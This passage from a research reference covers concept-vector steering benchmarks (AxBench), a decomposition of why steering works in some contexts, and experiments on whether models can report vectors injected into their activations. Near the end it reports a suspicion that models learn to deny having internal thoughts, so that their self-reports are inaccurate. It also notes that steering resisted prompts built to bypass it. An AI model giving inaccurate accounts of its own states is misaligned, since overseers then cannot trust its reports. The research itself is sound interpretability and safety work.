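Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For the methods with an adjustable step, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. The table averages the results over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
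| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added weight matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the given description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
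| Word frequencies | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well, as the distinction between filters and patterns predicts. Wu and colleagues scaled each method's steps by the largest value it gave on the detection texts, so the methods took steps of different lengths, and the gap in steering may not come from direction alone. Choosing the autoencoder's feature by its detection score also greatly improved detection without improving steering.

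Neither kind of CAV steered well. A reply with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of the replies steered with the difference of means got a zero on at least one of the three criteria. Stronger steering made replies less relevant for every method. Prompting scored higher in the larger model, with about 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while the difference of means scored about 0.24 in both.

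The high detection scores also need careful interpretation. Counting words scored 0.914, so much of the task is recognising vocabulary that GPT-4o-mini uses when it writes about a concept. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), AxBench's concepts are often very specific and not organised by domain, and its instructions were sampled at random rather than designed to test particular concepts. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the autoencoder labels tend to describe single words rather than abstract ideas, and that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' low scores.

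### Results that changed the ranking

Several later papers improved on the autoencoder scores by choosing features more carefully. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by their effect on the model's output instead of by when they are active, which raised steering scores in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. This raised the score for AxBench's concepts in one layer of Gemma-2-2B by 23%, but the starting score was only 0.140, and the method works by discarding some of the concepts.

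Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a stronger defence in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that is active throughout posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept the 50 best matches and set the steering strength for each feature separately. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though as a group they still steered less well than prompting.

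These scores are not directly comparable with AxBench's because Wu and colleagues chose the concepts first and then tested how well an autoencoder handled them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler. They showed that some features steer well when the label is right, but not that an autoencoder has a good feature for every concept a user may want.

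They steer by setting a feature to a fixed value. If z is the feature's current value, d its decoder vector and α the new value, this replaces the activations a with

a + (α − z)d

So it is the same operation as adding a concept vector, with a step that depends on the input, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

The other route is to train the vector for steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the reply with the concept more likely than the other, and removing the activations' component along it does the reverse. This substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting in Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Steering to suppress a concept also withstood prompts designed to get around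 the restriction, which often defeated a plain instruction to avoid the concept.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions to imitate what a steering prompt does inside the model. On two of AxBench's four concept sets, its best method scored higher than prompting. Its replies scored higher because they contained more of the concept, but in Gemma-2-2B they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a "shift adapter", another trained intervention, performed nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

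Other methods have caught up with prompting on some parts of AxBench, but they optimise the steered output directly. An ordinary CAV only summarises how two sets of activations differ, and these results don't improve its score.

### Labelled vectors and unlabelled features

A labelled vector lets the user choose which concept to test. Someone interested in sarcasm can collect sarcastic texts and compute a direction from them, rather than hope that an autoencoder has learned a feature for it. Examples can also be generated cheaply. Wu and colleagues put the cost at less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. Adding a concept doesn't require retraining anything, but the vector also reflects anything else the examples have in common.

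An autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to test. For example, a feature that is active on the word "filename" might have shown Marmello his web classifier's shortcut. However, a description of a feature can be wrong if it is based on a few texts. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that the features may not cover every concept in a model.

They value steering mainly as a check on feature descriptions. If raising a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label reflects more than a peculiarity of the texts used to find it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't expect it to replace prompting in practice.

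An analyst could combine the two approaches by using an autoencoder to find a candidate concept such as "filename", collecting otherwise similar texts with and without it, and computing a CAV and its TCAV score. Alternatively, the analyst could replace the CAV with the decoder vector in the formula for conceptual sensitivity, and so test thousands of features with the same gradients.

### Why a push works in one context and not in another

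Even a good vector doesn't have the same effect everywhere. To find out why, Shafran and Geva analysed how a small step along the vector changes the total probability of the words that express a concept. For "refusal", these might include "cannot" and "won't". They start with a conceptual sensitivity that uses this probability as the output.

Let r be 1 for each of the concept's words and 0 for all others, and let u list the rates at which the words' logits change along v. The softmax turns these into a change in probability at the rate

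S = Cov(r, u) = SD(u) × SD(r) × Corr(r, u)

where each word counts in proportion to its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is high if the step changes some logits much more than others. Responsiveness is high if the concept's words are neither very unlikely nor almost certain already. Alignment is high if the step favours those words over the alternatives.

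Suppose the next word can be one of three, and the concept is "green":

| Word | Probability | r | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| green | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| long | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The capacity is 0.7, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment 0.79, so their product, S, is 0.22. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the probability of "green" by about 0.022. If that probability had started at 0.002 instead of 0.2, the responsiveness would be 0.045. If the first two values of u were swapped, S would be −0.04. The logit for "green" would rise, but the logit for "blue" would rise faster, so "green" would become less likely.

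Shafran and Geva then took finite steps along differences of means in 16,000 passages of web text. In this experiment, mentioned at the start of this reference, the effect shrank sharply if capacity or responsiveness was low and could reverse if alignment was low. A small factor makes the derivative small by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite step has a small effect. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that local slopes can predict what steering does, despite the counterexample with a₁·a₂. However, the researchers computed the slopes separately for each passage, while TCAV reduces them to the share that are positive.

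Most directions barely affect the output. In a typical context, sensitivity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than probes, which is consistent with their steering better than probes in AxBench.

The context also limits which words a vector can promote. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Stronger steps promoted less likely tokens but damaged the text.

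The best direction for a concept also varies between contexts. When Shafran and Geva computed it separately for each context, the directions were almost perpendicular in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. The best direction in one context achieved at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another. Any fixed concept vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, which may be one reason for TCAV scores near 0.5.

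To improve steering, the researchers trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. The median steering score improved by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the new probes often did no better than a difference of means, which is much easier to compute.

### Can a model report the added vector?

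The experiments so far measure how an added vector affects the topic or tone of the text. Lindsey tested whether Claude models can also report that someone has added one. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey then added the vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", computed with the method described earlier.

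A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the concept, and said yes before mentioning it. Without the required order, a model could write about dust because of the vector, then infer from its own words that something had pushed it towards dust. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then corrected itself.

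Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The model usually reported nothing when the vector was too weak, and its replies became incoherent or entirely about the concept when the vector was too strong. In 100 trials without an added vector, the model never reported one, which makes a false positive rate above about 3% unlikely.

Lindsey also ran several controls:

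- The vectors might simply make the model say yes. Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the share of yes answers did not rise.
- The model might say yes to get a chance to mention the concept. Another version of the prompt let it talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.
- The effect might not require a concept at all. Random vectors had to be much larger before the model reported anything, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

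The prompt affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, adding a vector raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had identified the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and later asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model answered that it was intentional. This suggests its answer depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

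The first control is crucial because a smaller model fails it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and measured the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO". With a strong vector in the first layer, detection seemed to be 97% accurate. But the same vectors also pushed the model towards "YES" on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For vectors added to that layer, the logit difference rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999).

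Hahami and colleagues then asked questions for which a general bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help. They added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they added a vector to two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do both tasks only when the vector was added in early layers. The model could do these tasks by detecting tokens with unusual activations, so the results show that it can use information about the disturbance, but not that it recognises the concept.

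*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the mechanism in larger open models, mainly Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. Gemma, too, detected some of the vectors without false positives, even when the prompt included the false statement that injections were rare. The ability depended on training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported a vector in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been added. In another model, OLMo, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false positives fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

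Training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts. If so, a low success rate partly reflects this learned denial.

They also tested whether a single direction that favours yes explains detection. They divided the concepts into those the model often detected and those it rarely did, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. Detection of the often-detected concepts fell from 66% to 39% when they swapped only the component along this direction with one from the other group, and to 44% when they swapped everything except that component. This direction therefore matters a great deal but doesn't fully explain detection.

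In a further test, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the activations. They then repeated the test with the opposite vector. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injected thought in both cases. A single direction that favours yes can't produce this, because if adding a vector raises the answer's logit, adding its opposite would lower it. The response therefore has to be non-linear, as with the steps of 1 and −1 in the a₁·a₂ example.
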